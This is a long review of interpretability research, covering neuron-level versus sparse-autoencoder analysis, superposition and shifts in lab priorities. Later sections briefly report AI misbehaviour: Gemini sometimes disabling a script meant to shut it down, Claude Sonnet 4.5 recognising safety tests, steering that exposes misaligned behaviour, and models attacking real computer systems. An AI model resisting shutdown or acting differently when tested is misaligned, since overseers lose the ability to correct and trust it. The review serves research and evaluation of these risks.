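Cammarata now believes that neuron 4e:55 detects a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article about the essay. The journalist 高 (2026) adds in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that the neuron also responds to the pointed faces of foxes and to V-shaped jets of flame or water, and that round things push its output the other way. These extra examples matter because almost any two objects have some shape in common, so a V detector should also respond to V shapes that are neither cats nor cars.

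In 高's account, the original mistake came partly from feature visualisation, the standard tool of the time. Researchers used an algorithm to adjust an image until it maximised a neuron's output, then examined the result. But InceptionV1 had been trained on many photographs of cats and dogs. The algorithm could raise the output by adding whiskers or fur, so the image looked like an animal even if the neuron was responding to something else. Cammarata's team adjusted the algorithm so that its images activated the network more like real photographs do, and also looked at what lowers each neuron's output.

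The team reinterpreted the car circuit too. 高 reports that its "dog" neurons respond to things that face the camera and look the same on both sides. A car seen from the front fits that description, and the signal goes to later car neurons as well as later dog neurons. Cammarata adds that no later neuron uses the combination that was supposed to hide the car. He never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no published example.

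One striking example and one circuit were weak evidence for a general theory of networks. The theory also rested on the low scores of 2023, which came from language models. But if Cammarata is right about those scores, an imperfect tool helped create the theory that led researchers to a different tool.

### The network was partly to blame

Cammarata blames the tools only in part. The late layers still come out messy when he retrains InceptionV1 with its original design. With modern improvements to the design and the same size and training data, he finds 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, whereas almost none were in the early work. Because he examined both retrained versions recently, the difference between them probably comes from the networks rather than the tools. He concludes that the old design made the late layers overflow and that weak tools then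 made them look worse than they were.

He also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had neurons for particular kinds. Superposition seems to predict instead that unrelated things would share a neuron in a network with limited capacity.

A more extreme experiment cut an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. According to 高, all ten were interpretable. One detected curves and rings, replacing ten separate detectors for curves at different angles. This is weaker evidence against superposition than it looks, because curves occur in nearly every photograph and interference is worst for features that often occur together. A supporter of superposition would expect overlapping storage for rare features, such as particular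 breeds of dog, rather than for curves.

Cammarata explains neurons that seem to have several functions as the result of "recursive generalization". In this account, a neuron starts by responding to one thing, then adds related things during training, and then things related to those. In one language model, a neuron for "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think them unrelated.

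The danger is that a patient researcher can connect almost anything by a chain of associations. One example is a neuron that starts by responding to yellow rapeseed flowers and ends up responding to dogs in a field and to broccoli. After training, this would be hard to tell from superposition. The order in which the responses appear during training can distinguish the two, because recursive generalization predicts that the intermediate links appear first. Cammarata says that the pattern holds wherever he has watched neurons develop.

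He reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. He counts "poles" instead of neurons, treating a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. Roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3.

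The figures of 1.7 and 90 per cent are not directly comparable, because they come from different models and different scoring methods. Counting poles also makes a high score easier to reach, because a neuron with two unrelated functions, one for each sign, can still count as two clean poles. If the failing poles were scattered at random, a rate of 90 per cent for poles would mean that only about 81 per cent of neurons were clean on both sides.

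### Circuits made of neurons

The best evidence that researchers' methods had made neurons look bad appeared in November 2025, almost a year before the essay. Arora and colleagues kept the model and task fixed and changed the method one step at a time to show the effect of each change.

Their first change concerned what to count as a neuron. In each layer of a language model, a block called the MLP contains the neurons. If their outputs on some word are h₁, h₂ and so on, the block produces the sum

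h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + h₃w₃ + …

where each w is a fixed vector that belongs to one neuron. The model adds this sum to the residual stream, a running total that all its layers read from and write to. Earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders had looked at the coordinates of the finished sum, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed. Arora and colleagues used the outputs h₁, h₂, h₃ themselves.

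They tested Llama 3.1 8B on grammatical agreement, for example whether it continues "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" or "has". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on this choice, kept the top ones, and set the rest to their average outputs. To measure how well the remaining circuit did, they calculated

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_model − m_empty)

Here m is how strongly the model prefers the correct verb, and "empty" means every neuron is set to its average output. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model. The researchers also ran the opposite test, setting only the circuit's neurons to their average outputs and checking that the preference disappeared.

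Using the neurons' own outputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller than using the coordinates of the sum. Autoencoder features still had a slight advantage, but it disappeared when the researchers also changed how they estimated each neuron's effect. The usual method moves activations gradually between two inputs and averages the results, which can be noisy in deep networks. The new method, RelP, estimates effects using a version of the model that replaces non-linear steps with linear approximations. The researchers still tested the finished circuits on the original model, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores.

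This undermines the claim that neuron circuits are too spread out to use, at least for agreement. It doesn't show that a person can understand each of the 200 neurons. To investigate that, Arora and colleagues turned to a task that Anthropic had studied with transcoders, in which a model must work out which state a city is in to name the state's capital. They found small sets of neurons for steps such as going from city to state, and could change the model's answer by altering them. On this task, unlike in the addition examples, two tools led to similar accounts.

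### Descriptions that predict a neuron

Cammarata's essay rests on technical results from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Most neurons in such a model belong to groups called experts, and a component called the router chooses a few experts for each word.

They first switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' outputs on each word, which raised the model's loss in predicting text by 2.9 per cent. They take this to mean that neurons have most of their effect when they fire strongly. In their data, most of a neuron's influence came from the top 3 per cent and the bottom 3 per cent of its range.

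They then asked what each neuron does when it fires strongly. The passages that activate a neuron can seem unrelated even if the neuron does the same thing with all of them, so the researchers traced which earlier neurons drove each firing and which later neurons used it. They grouped firings with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Because a grouping method may find a few groups in almost anything, the study includes baselines with random directions. The researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

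AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote a description of each one. A language model that saw only the description could tell random text from passages in which the neuron fired with 95 per cent accuracy. It could also guess the neuron's output word by word. When the researchers switched the neuron off and replaced its output with these guesses, they repaired 73 per cent of the maximum damage that such a replacement could repair. The descriptions also helped a model write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

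The first of these tests is easy to pass. The description "Colorado" will separate passages about Denver from random text even if it misses half of what the neuron does. A harder test would use passages on neighbouring subjects, such as other western states. Passing the writing test shows that the description is partly right about what excites the neuron, but gives little information about what else might excite it. The word-by-word test is the most demanding because mistakes in either direction lower the score, although it applies only where the neuron fires strongly.

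### What a neuron adds

Anthropic's researchers, who had done much to popularise sparse autoencoders, also returned to studying neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also on text about the John who wrote a Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". A researcher who compared only the inputs would call the neuron polysemantic, and an automated description based on what activates it does not mention the name.

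A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector. If it served two unrelated concepts, that vector would have to contain both, and the neuron would tend to add both whenever it fired. Shone and Dunlap found this in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled.

Shone and Dunlap also answered two other objections to studying neurons. One was that concepts seem to change their form from layer to layer, so a neuron in layer 10 would be hard to compare with one in layer 20. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The other objection was that the model spreads facts over many neurons. They found that it does, and that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but most of the neurons involved represent something related to the fact. The spread of facts over neurons may partly explain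 why causal tracing did not reveal the best place to edit a fact, since there may be no single place.

They translated a neuron's vector into words using the J-lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) had introduced in July. The J-lens measures how small changes to the residual stream would affect the words the model goes on to produce, and averages this over many places in many texts. This gives one linear map for each layer, from activations to words.

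Gurnee and colleagues designed the J-lens to bring out concepts that a model is ready to put into words, which they describe as a small part of its processing. A neuron that tracks brackets or position in a sentence may do useful work that no word expresses. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, add that some of the places included in the lens's average are very noisy and corrupt it. They built an improved version, and repeating the 1 per cent measurement with it would show how much that figure depends on the lens.

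Shone and Dunlap also have evidence that does not depend on how anyone labels a neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they used neurons to detect harmful text and to steer models. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models.

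### What counts as one meaning

The John neuron would have been a textbook case of polysemanticity in 2020, but in 2026 it appears in an argument that neurons are clean. The classification changed because researchers had started to use a different definition, not because of anything about the neuron.

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 conference paper, lists five criteria that researchers use when they say that a unit has a single meaning:

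- It fires on a coherent set of inputs.
- It reliably detects a particular concept.
- A short description in ordinary language covers its behaviour.
- It plays a single causal role in the model's computation.
- Nobody can split it into smaller components.

A unit can pass one of these criteria and fail another. The John neuron fails the first, at least if we judge its inputs by subject, but may well pass the fourth. The paper argues that only two criteria define a single meaning: the unit must correspond to one variable that affects the computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. Coherent inputs are useful but inconclusive evidence, and a short description is merely convenient for people.

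By this standard, the work on modes and on what neurons add addresses a better question than the 2023 ratings did, because both deal with a neuron's effects. But people can still disagree about what "the chosen level of detail" should be. Splitting the John neuron's firings into hacking and scripture would improve an explanation of why a model has information about John the Ripper, but not of why it wrote "John". Cammarata similarly admits that his 90 per cent depends on what counts as one thing, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages do. He thinks the reason things share a neuron matters more.

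### The critics

*Media Monitor* describes three sceptical responses to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of what goes on inside leading models, and thought the essay would make the public too hopeful about the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much.

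Hilton's 0.01 per cent and Cammarata's 90 per cent can both be right, because they measure different things. Someone could label almost every neuron in a model and still be unable to say how thousands of them together produce an answer. Jonas and Kording's microprocessor study illustrates how large that gap can be. Cammarata accepts that some readers took his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

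The most detailed challenge is about sparsity. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test by Tigges and colleagues on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The team measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. Seventeen models were dense, meaning they have no router and all their neurons are available for every token.

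| Dense family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed fell as the models in each family grew, from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent in Gemma 3. But the number needed still rose, because the larger models have so many more neurons. Anyone who wants to follow a whole computation has to examine all the neurons needed, and 286,000 for a single token is far more than a person could examine.

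The figure of 7.8 per cent for Goodfire's model also depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts that the router had chosen, but left intact a shared expert that is always on. With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons. If all these neurons are ranked together, it needs 12 per cent. The router may also explain part of the result. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. When the team sorted the tokens with a simple clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the selectivity came from sorting the tokens. The team has not run this check on Goodfire's model and warns against assuming the same result there.

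These results limit the claim about sparsity, but the paper's title goes beyond them, because a model could need 286,000 neurons per token even if each had a single clear function. The team plans a separate study of Cammarata's 90 per cent.

Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, compared the neurons of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, with another set of directions, the principal components of its activations. The first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. A few components accounted for much of the variation. The most important components gave a more complete account of the network than the most important neurons, and people in a user study found them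 significantly easier to interpret.

Cammarata could reply that AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1 and may share its faults. That is plausible, but Cammarata would then be conceding that neurons are not the natural units of every network. The case for neurons in newer models would also be incomplete, because showing that neurons are readable does not show that they are more readable than every alternative. A user study like Dey's that compared neurons, principal components and autoencoder features in a modern language model would be a fairer test than any of the scores above.

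### A product of the new tools?

New tools could make neurons look more interpretable than they are, just as weaker tools may have made them look less so. Much depends on how strong an activation must be before researchers count it. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron that activates most strongly for the Titanic and more weakly for other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. It therefore appears to respond to one subject at a high threshold and to several related ones at a low threshold. In the small samples he examined more closely, about 97 per cent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations were considered.

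Tigges and colleagues have a good reason for a high threshold, since the model predicts text almost as well without the weak firings. But if a model needed some weak firings only to solve an unusual kind of problem, removing them might make it fail at those problems while hardly changing its average loss on ordinary text.

The choice of neurons can also make a study's results look better than they are. *Do we need sparsity afterall?* found that neurons in general in Gemma 2 2B were active on 10 to 25 per cent of tokens, which is not especially selective. The neurons with the highest estimated effect on the output behaved in a much more structured way. These neurons could look polysemantic on a single prompt but make sense when the researcher compared slightly different prompts. A study that selects neurons by their effect will therefore tend to see the more orderly ones. This is reasonable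 for explaining a behaviour, but the sample would be biased for estimating how many neurons are clean.

A neuron's description also depends on the texts used to produce it. The pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises Goodfire's work but points out that people took up interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in untested situations. A description based on ordinary text can be accurate for all of that text and still miss what the neuron does in such a situation. Nobody outside the leading laboratories can tell whether the results hold for those laboratories' unpublished designs.

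Automated description needs the most care, because an AI agent asked to describe a neuron can easily find a theme. Heap and colleagues showed that automated scores for autoencoder features were about as high in some random networks as in trained ones. Researchers could run a similar test on the agents by giving them neurons from a network with random weights, without telling them, and counting how often they reported a "main job". If they did so for close to 90 per cent of the neurons, the estimate for Qwen3-32B would be weak evidence about what training had produced.

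Some of the tools' errors make neurons look worse, though. Cammarata found that one tool had listed unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron because it used only the words before each firing, when the neuron was often predicting that the next word would be "boat". Arora and colleagues' comparison is also hard to dismiss as wishful interpretation, because it involved no descriptions and the final test used the unaltered model.

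### Neurons and the residual stream

Some of the dispute may disappear if the two sides are talking about different parts of a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons. One reason is that superposition is much more necessary in the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the 32 layers together contain more than 450,000 neurons that write to a residual stream of only 4,096 dimensions, so the vectors they write have to overlap. A network could therefore have no superposition among its neurons even if they communicate through a residual stream that does have it.

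Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Another reason to doubt that superposition is common in the MLPs is that a method for decomposing weights found fewer working components there than neurons, where one would expect more if it were. These arguments concern what a well-trained network near full capacity ought to do, so they need support from direct measurements.

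On this view, sparse autoencoders could be useful on the residual stream even if individual neurons are clean. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, similarly regards MLPs as "fairly sparse and tractable already", according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. He expects researchers to need other tools for the residual stream and for attention, the part of the model that moves information between words.

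## What the record of the field shows

In just over a decade, interpretability researchers moved from studying neurons to studying directions, then partly returned to neurons. The dates of these changes help test two suspicions. The first is that sparse autoencoders gave researchers the idea of linear features, which would mean the tool should be older than the idea. The second is that tools keep researchers from abandoning a theory. If so, researchers should have kept using the same tools after bad results.

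### Linear features before sparse autoencoders

The idea that a network stores things as vectors that add up is much older than the tools researchers now use to look for those vectors. Lee Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, traces it back at least to Paul Smolensky, who in 1990 proposed a way for networks to represent structured things such as sentences. Each vector depended on both a word and its role, and the sentence's vector was the sum of these. "Ann as subject" plus "Bob as object" therefore gave a different total from "Bob as subject" plus "Ann as object". In 2013, the arithmetic with "king" and "queen" showed that networks can learn something similar without anyone designing it.

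Superposition is a newer idea, but it also came before sparse autoencoders became popular. Sharkey thinks Gabriel Goh may have been the first to write about it, in 2016, and that Chris Olah and colleagues were probably the first to use it to explain polysemantic neurons, in 2018. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in tiny networks in 2022. One network had only two dimensions for five features. When the features were rarely present, it represented all five, in directions spaced like the corners of a pentagon. Sharkey and others began trying sparse autoencoders on language models soon afterwards.

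The sparse autoencoder itself descends from a theory of the brain. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field wanted to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond to lines at particular angles. They looked for a list of small patterns that could rebuild patches of nature photographs, with only a few patterns in use at a time, by minimising

‖patch − sum of patterns‖² + λ × penalty on the patterns' strengths

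Olshausen and Field's objective has the same form as a sparse autoencoder's loss, but they searched for the best pattern strengths for each image patch separately, whereas an autoencoder's encoder computes them in one step. The resulting patterns were short bars and edges, much like the lines that Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells respond to. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) trace the two usual ways of making autoencoders sparse, a penalty on the total strength and the TopK rule, to later work on images from 2011 and 2014 respectively.

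Given these dates, researchers cannot have arrived at the theory that models are made of directions by running sparse autoencoders on language models and seeing lists of directions. But the theory could still owe something to sparse coding, the older method behind sparse autoencoders. A team that included Olshausen used sparse coding to analyse a language model in 2021, a year before Elhage and colleagues published their paper. Elhage and colleagues also suggested in their paper that sparse coding could recover features from superposition, so they knew of the method by then, whether or not it had led them to the theory.

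Sharkey suspects that interpretability researchers also inherited their focus on activations from neuroscience. Neuroscientists mostly study the activity of cells rather than the strengths of their connections, perhaps because connections are much harder to measure. Interpretability researchers can read every weight exactly, yet they too have mostly studied activations. A simpler explanation is that researchers need activations to see what a network does with a particular input.

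The dates fit the claim about acceptance better. The theory of linear features had existed for decades, but Lee and colleagues counted uses of the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" and found that it became common only in 2024, after sparse autoencoders had caught on. Psychologists, too, adopted theories of the mind as a statistician only after statistical tests had become routine. But counting the phrase would miss someone who already believed in linear features in 2015, when the phrase hardly existed.

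### A stronger claim than the evidence supported

Sparse autoencoders did not create the theory, but they may have changed it. In 2024 a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, writing in a personal capacity, warned against the "strong feature hypothesis". This hypothesis makes two claims: that a network represents everything as directions, which is the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, and that a person can understand each direction by itself. If both claims are true, a long enough list of features describes the whole network, and someone could check a model's safety by going through the list.

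Autoencoders had shown only that many directions have recognisable meanings. Other directions might matter to the network without meaning anything to a person. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times has to keep count, but the count need not correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a network had a direction for such a count, researchers would struggle to identify it from the texts that activate it.

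A network may also have abilities that it does not represent as features. A chess program might choose one move over another because of a search 200 moves deep, without representing the reason anywhere. Even a clear feature can leave most of the network's method unexplained. A feature for Arabic text might detect only the alphabet or might depend on grammar, which are very different ways of recognising Arabic.

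The critic had the impression that some people held the strong feature hypothesis, but he was more concerned about research practices that assumed it. These included rating features by how easily someone could describe the texts that activate them, and continually adding to the list of features. Anthropic's researchers produced a list of 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet and speculated that there might be orders of magnitude more, partly because the model could state facts for which they had found no feature. Those missing features are a good reason to keep looking only if the model needs a separate direction for each fact. The tool therefore encouraged a theory, or at least research practices that make little sense without it.

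*mech interp lacks good paradigms* (2024) describes a hypothetical researcher who makes a similar mistake about a gas. The researcher studies a quantity that rises both when the gas warms and when two different gases mix, and concludes that it "must be polysemantic". A physicist would recognise the quantity as entropy, which has a single definition that covers both cases.

### Convenient demonstrations

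In *EIS XIII*, Stephen Casper (2024) objected to how Anthropic presented its work on Claude 3 Sonnet. He called its examples cherry-picked "streetlight demos", after the story of a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. Anthropic started with features that its autoencoder had found and showed what they could do. Casper wanted researchers to start with a list of changes that somebody wants to make to a model, and to compare autoencoders with other ways of making those changes.

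Casper had published ten predictions about Anthropic's paper beforehand, each with a probability p. He gave the paper 1 − p points for each prediction that came true and −p for each one that did not. Three came true, and the score was −0.74. Under this rule, the score equals the number of predictions that came true minus the sum of all ten probabilities, so the probabilities must have added up to 3.74. That sum is also the number of predictions Casper expected to come true, so the paper fell only slightly short of his expectations. More importantly, Anthropic had not shown that autoencoders could find and remove a harmful behaviour as well as other methods could.

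Readers replied that it was worth finding out whether the method works on a large model, and that independent researchers could not have run that experiment. Casper agreed that autoencoder research was worthwhile. He also accepted that a fair comparison would be difficult, because an autoencoder takes a lot of resources to train before anyone can use it to make any change.

Research outside Anthropic also lacked comparisons. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says that autoencoders had been the field's "hot topic" for a year and a half, but that few studies had rigorously compared how useful they were with how useful standard methods were. Most studies measured how well autoencoders rebuilt activations. Researchers could therefore keep improving autoencoders' scores on this measure without learning whether another tool would have worked better.

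Social divisions may have made such comparisons less likely. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe argued in *Mechanistic?* (2024) that the term "mechanistic interpretability" refers partly to a type of research and partly to a community. That community grew up alongside an older one in academic natural language processing that also studied language models. Two groups studying the same models with different tools could provide the comparison needed to test the claim about acceptance. But the older group had used linear probes for years, so if both groups believe in linear features, their agreement isn't independent support.

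### What ready-made tools make easy

Researchers also choose methods because someone has already written the software. TransformerLens is a free library for reading or replacing activations in many open language models with a few lines of code. SAELens is a library for training and loading sparse autoencoders. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, more than 400 trained autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. On the website Neuronpedia, anyone can type in a sentence, see which features respond and read automatic descriptions of them. The circuit-tracer library draws attribution graphs using pretrained transcoders.

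With these tools, a student can look up features or patch activations in an afternoon. Other work is still slow. Researchers have to train their own autoencoders to study a model that has no ready-made ones, or to run null tests on random networks, because ready-made autoencoders come from trained networks. Curved structures also take extra work to study, since a researcher has to find out which features belong together.

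New tools often arrive ready to use. Ayonrinde and Lindsey released their improved J-lens with code, trained lenses and a demonstration on Neuronpedia. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers to try the simplest methods first, but adds that attribution graphs should be a standard tool for anyone who already has the transcoders. This is sensible advice for solving a practical problem, but it also means that two researchers with the same question may collect different evidence because others have built different tools for their models.

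Nobody appears to have measured how these packages affect researchers' conclusions, and there are no good figures for how many studies depend on each one. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worked on the practical kind of interpretability that Google DeepMind recommends. The estimate doesn't cover which software they used, but a few popular packages could easily shape the habits of such a small group.

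One could test whether ready-made autoencoders influence researchers' conclusions by comparing studies of the same behaviour in Gemma 2, which had them, and in a similar model that did not. If they do, researchers should describe the behaviour in terms of sparse features more often when they study Gemma 2.

Shared tools can also produce evidence against the theories behind them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind noted that if you type an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia, the features that activate often don't match any clear explanation. Before such websites existed, most readers saw only the examples that researchers had chosen to publish.

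### Google DeepMind changes course

In April 2024, the two main goals of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team were to run sparse autoencoders on larger models and to study the autoencoders themselves (Nanda, 2024, *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*). In 2025 the team gave this work a lower priority, partly because of an experiment by Smith and colleagues.

The researchers trained detectors to identify harmful requests, including ones that used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, from different sources and with new jailbreaks. Some of the prompts contained harmful text but asked for something harmless, such as repeating the text in capitals. The researchers expected autoencoder features to work well on the new prompts, because a detector that uses only a few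 meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on new kinds of prompt. A detector using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples, and detectors using about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones. Linear probes also did worse on the new ones when the researchers trained them on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations, so the autoencoder had probably discarded some of the relevant information.

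Although the autoencoder did poorly, the experiment gives some support to the linear representation hypothesis, because the probe that worked was itself a direction. The experiment counts against the stronger belief that an autoencoder's list contains the concepts a researcher will need. Smith and colleagues add that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe may have combined many other concepts.

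The experiment also showed that the choice of training data can affect the results of a ready-made tool. The Gemma Scope autoencoders for the chat version of Gemma were trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, rather than on the model's own conversations. Smith and colleagues trained them further on conversations, which closed only about half the gap between them and linear probes. A researcher who used the original autoencoders could have mistaken a fault in the training data for a limit of autoencoders in general.

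Other studies had similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) concluded that researchers need to compare autoencoders with strong alternatives. In their tests, which Peng and colleagues summarise, detectors for 113 properties of text worked no better with autoencoder features than with the model's own activations, even when examples were scarce or some labels were wrong. In a separate evaluation with 500 concepts, asking a model to mention a concept worked better than strengthening the matching feature. All three studies used Gemma 2, so the evidence against autoencoders also comes largely from models for which ready-made ones exist.

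Smith and colleagues concluded that the field had probably invested too much in autoencoders. In December 2025 the team went further, proposing to judge methods by whether they help with a specific task. Nanda said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he had not learned much in the first half of 2024, when the team was trying to improve its reconstruction scores.

The team's favourite example was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behaviour in safety tests but was unusually good at recognising them. Researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about being in a test and on a prompt about talking to a real user, then subtracted it from the model's activations as it ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Despite all the work that had gone into autoencoders, they did no better than this simple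 method.

A Google DeepMind team investigated why Gemini sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. They read its written reasoning and found confusion about whether to finish the task or allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, Gemini always complied, so they did not need to look inside the model. They admit that interpretability researchers, including themselves, have a strong bias towards "fancy" techniques.

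A team that had spent much of a year on a tool published results against it and changed its plans, which is good evidence that researchers need not stay committed to a tool they have invested in. But a tool's usefulness is not a direct test of a theory, because subtracting a vector can change a model's behaviour even if nobody understands what the vector represents. The tasks used to measure usefulness can also mislead. The team gives the example of a lie detector that detects only open admissions of lying, which would do well on an easy test and fail against real deception.

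### A different use for the same tool

Peng and colleagues think the negative results come mostly from tasks in which the researcher already knows which concept to look for. A probe needs labelled examples of that concept, and a user who wants a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge can just ask it to. They argue that autoencoders are more useful when the researcher is trying to discover the concept. For instance, a researcher studying why people click on headlines might not have thought of surprise as a reason. An autoencoder provides thousands of candidate concepts, and the researcher can check which ones predict clicks.

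If they are right, the choice of tasks gave probes an advantage. A researcher who can label harmful requests has already done the work an autoencoder is supposed to save. Nanda similarly came to think that autoencoders were "pretty great" at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but did worse than simpler methods when he already knew the concept he was looking for.

However, Peng and colleagues drew this distinction after seeing the results, and they describe only two positive cases in detail. Some evidence also conflicts with it. Finding an accidental pattern in a dataset is a kind of discovery, and autoencoders helped Smith and colleagues notice that harmful and harmless prompts differed in their formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also detect accidental patterns and poor data. Testing the proposal requires more comparisons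 in which every method has to discover something the researchers did not specify.

For some purposes, this use of autoencoders hardly depends on the theory behind them. A social scientist can test whether surprise predicts clicks on new headlines, and the result does not depend on how the language model represents surprise. But someone who wants to know how the model works still needs evidence that the model uses the surprise feature.

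### Waves and crises

Sharkey describes these changes using Thomas Kuhn's philosophy of science. Kuhn argued that scientists in an established field share a paradigm, a set of concepts, methods and standards, until unsolved problems accumulate and cause a crisis. In Sharkey's view, interpretability inherited its paradigm from neuroscience and has had two "waves" within it. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers mostly studied neurons, and polysemantic neurons caused a crisis. In the second, from 2022, they mostly studied directions, and in 2025 results from Smith and colleagues helped cause another.

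Sharkey lists several problems that the second wave had not solved, including the lack of a satisfactory definition of a feature. Short lists of features leave some out, but longer lists split features into narrower ones. Specific features can also "absorb" general ones. For example, a feature for words that begin with "s" may fail to respond to "snake" because the list has a separate feature for snakes.

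Sharkey hopes that parameter decomposition will help. This method splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into parts that add up to the original weights, so nothing in the network is left out. The parts are meant to be simple, with as few as possible used on each input. If one part stores the fact that the sky is blue, researchers should be able to remove it without affecting the network's answers about anything else. But Sharkey acknowledged in 2025 that the method did not yet work reliably on large networks.

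AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025), a podcast interview, introduces Sharkey as best known for his early work on sparse autoencoders. His move to another method is more evidence that people can abandon a tool they helped to popularise. However, his team was developing a possible successor, which gave him a reason to see a crisis. The successor also keeps two of the autoencoder's assumptions: that researchers should describe a network as a sum, and that only a few parts should matter at a time.

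His account does not fit later events especially well either. Much of the interest in 2026 went to neurons, which belonged to his first wave, and not everyone had lost faith in the second. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga reports that autoencoders did not help in personal research but still calls them the best attempt so far at separating the concepts in a language model.

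### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team's priorities had "shifted substantially" over the past year. The team now focuses more on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing how models think.

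Lindsey's reasons include changes in the models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only what it writes may miss more. Anthropic also needs to investigate misbehavior by its models, such as attacks on real computer systems. These reasons for working on different problems would apply even if every earlier finding about features and circuits were correct. Anthropic's change is therefore weaker evidence of self-correction than Google DeepMind's, which followed from tests of the tool.

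Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 still called sparse autoencoders a valuable tool and introduced a new variant. Many of the alternatives are also linear, including the usual kind of probe, most steering, single neurons and even the improved J-lens. Researchers have therefore been able to replace one tool with another while still assuming linearity.

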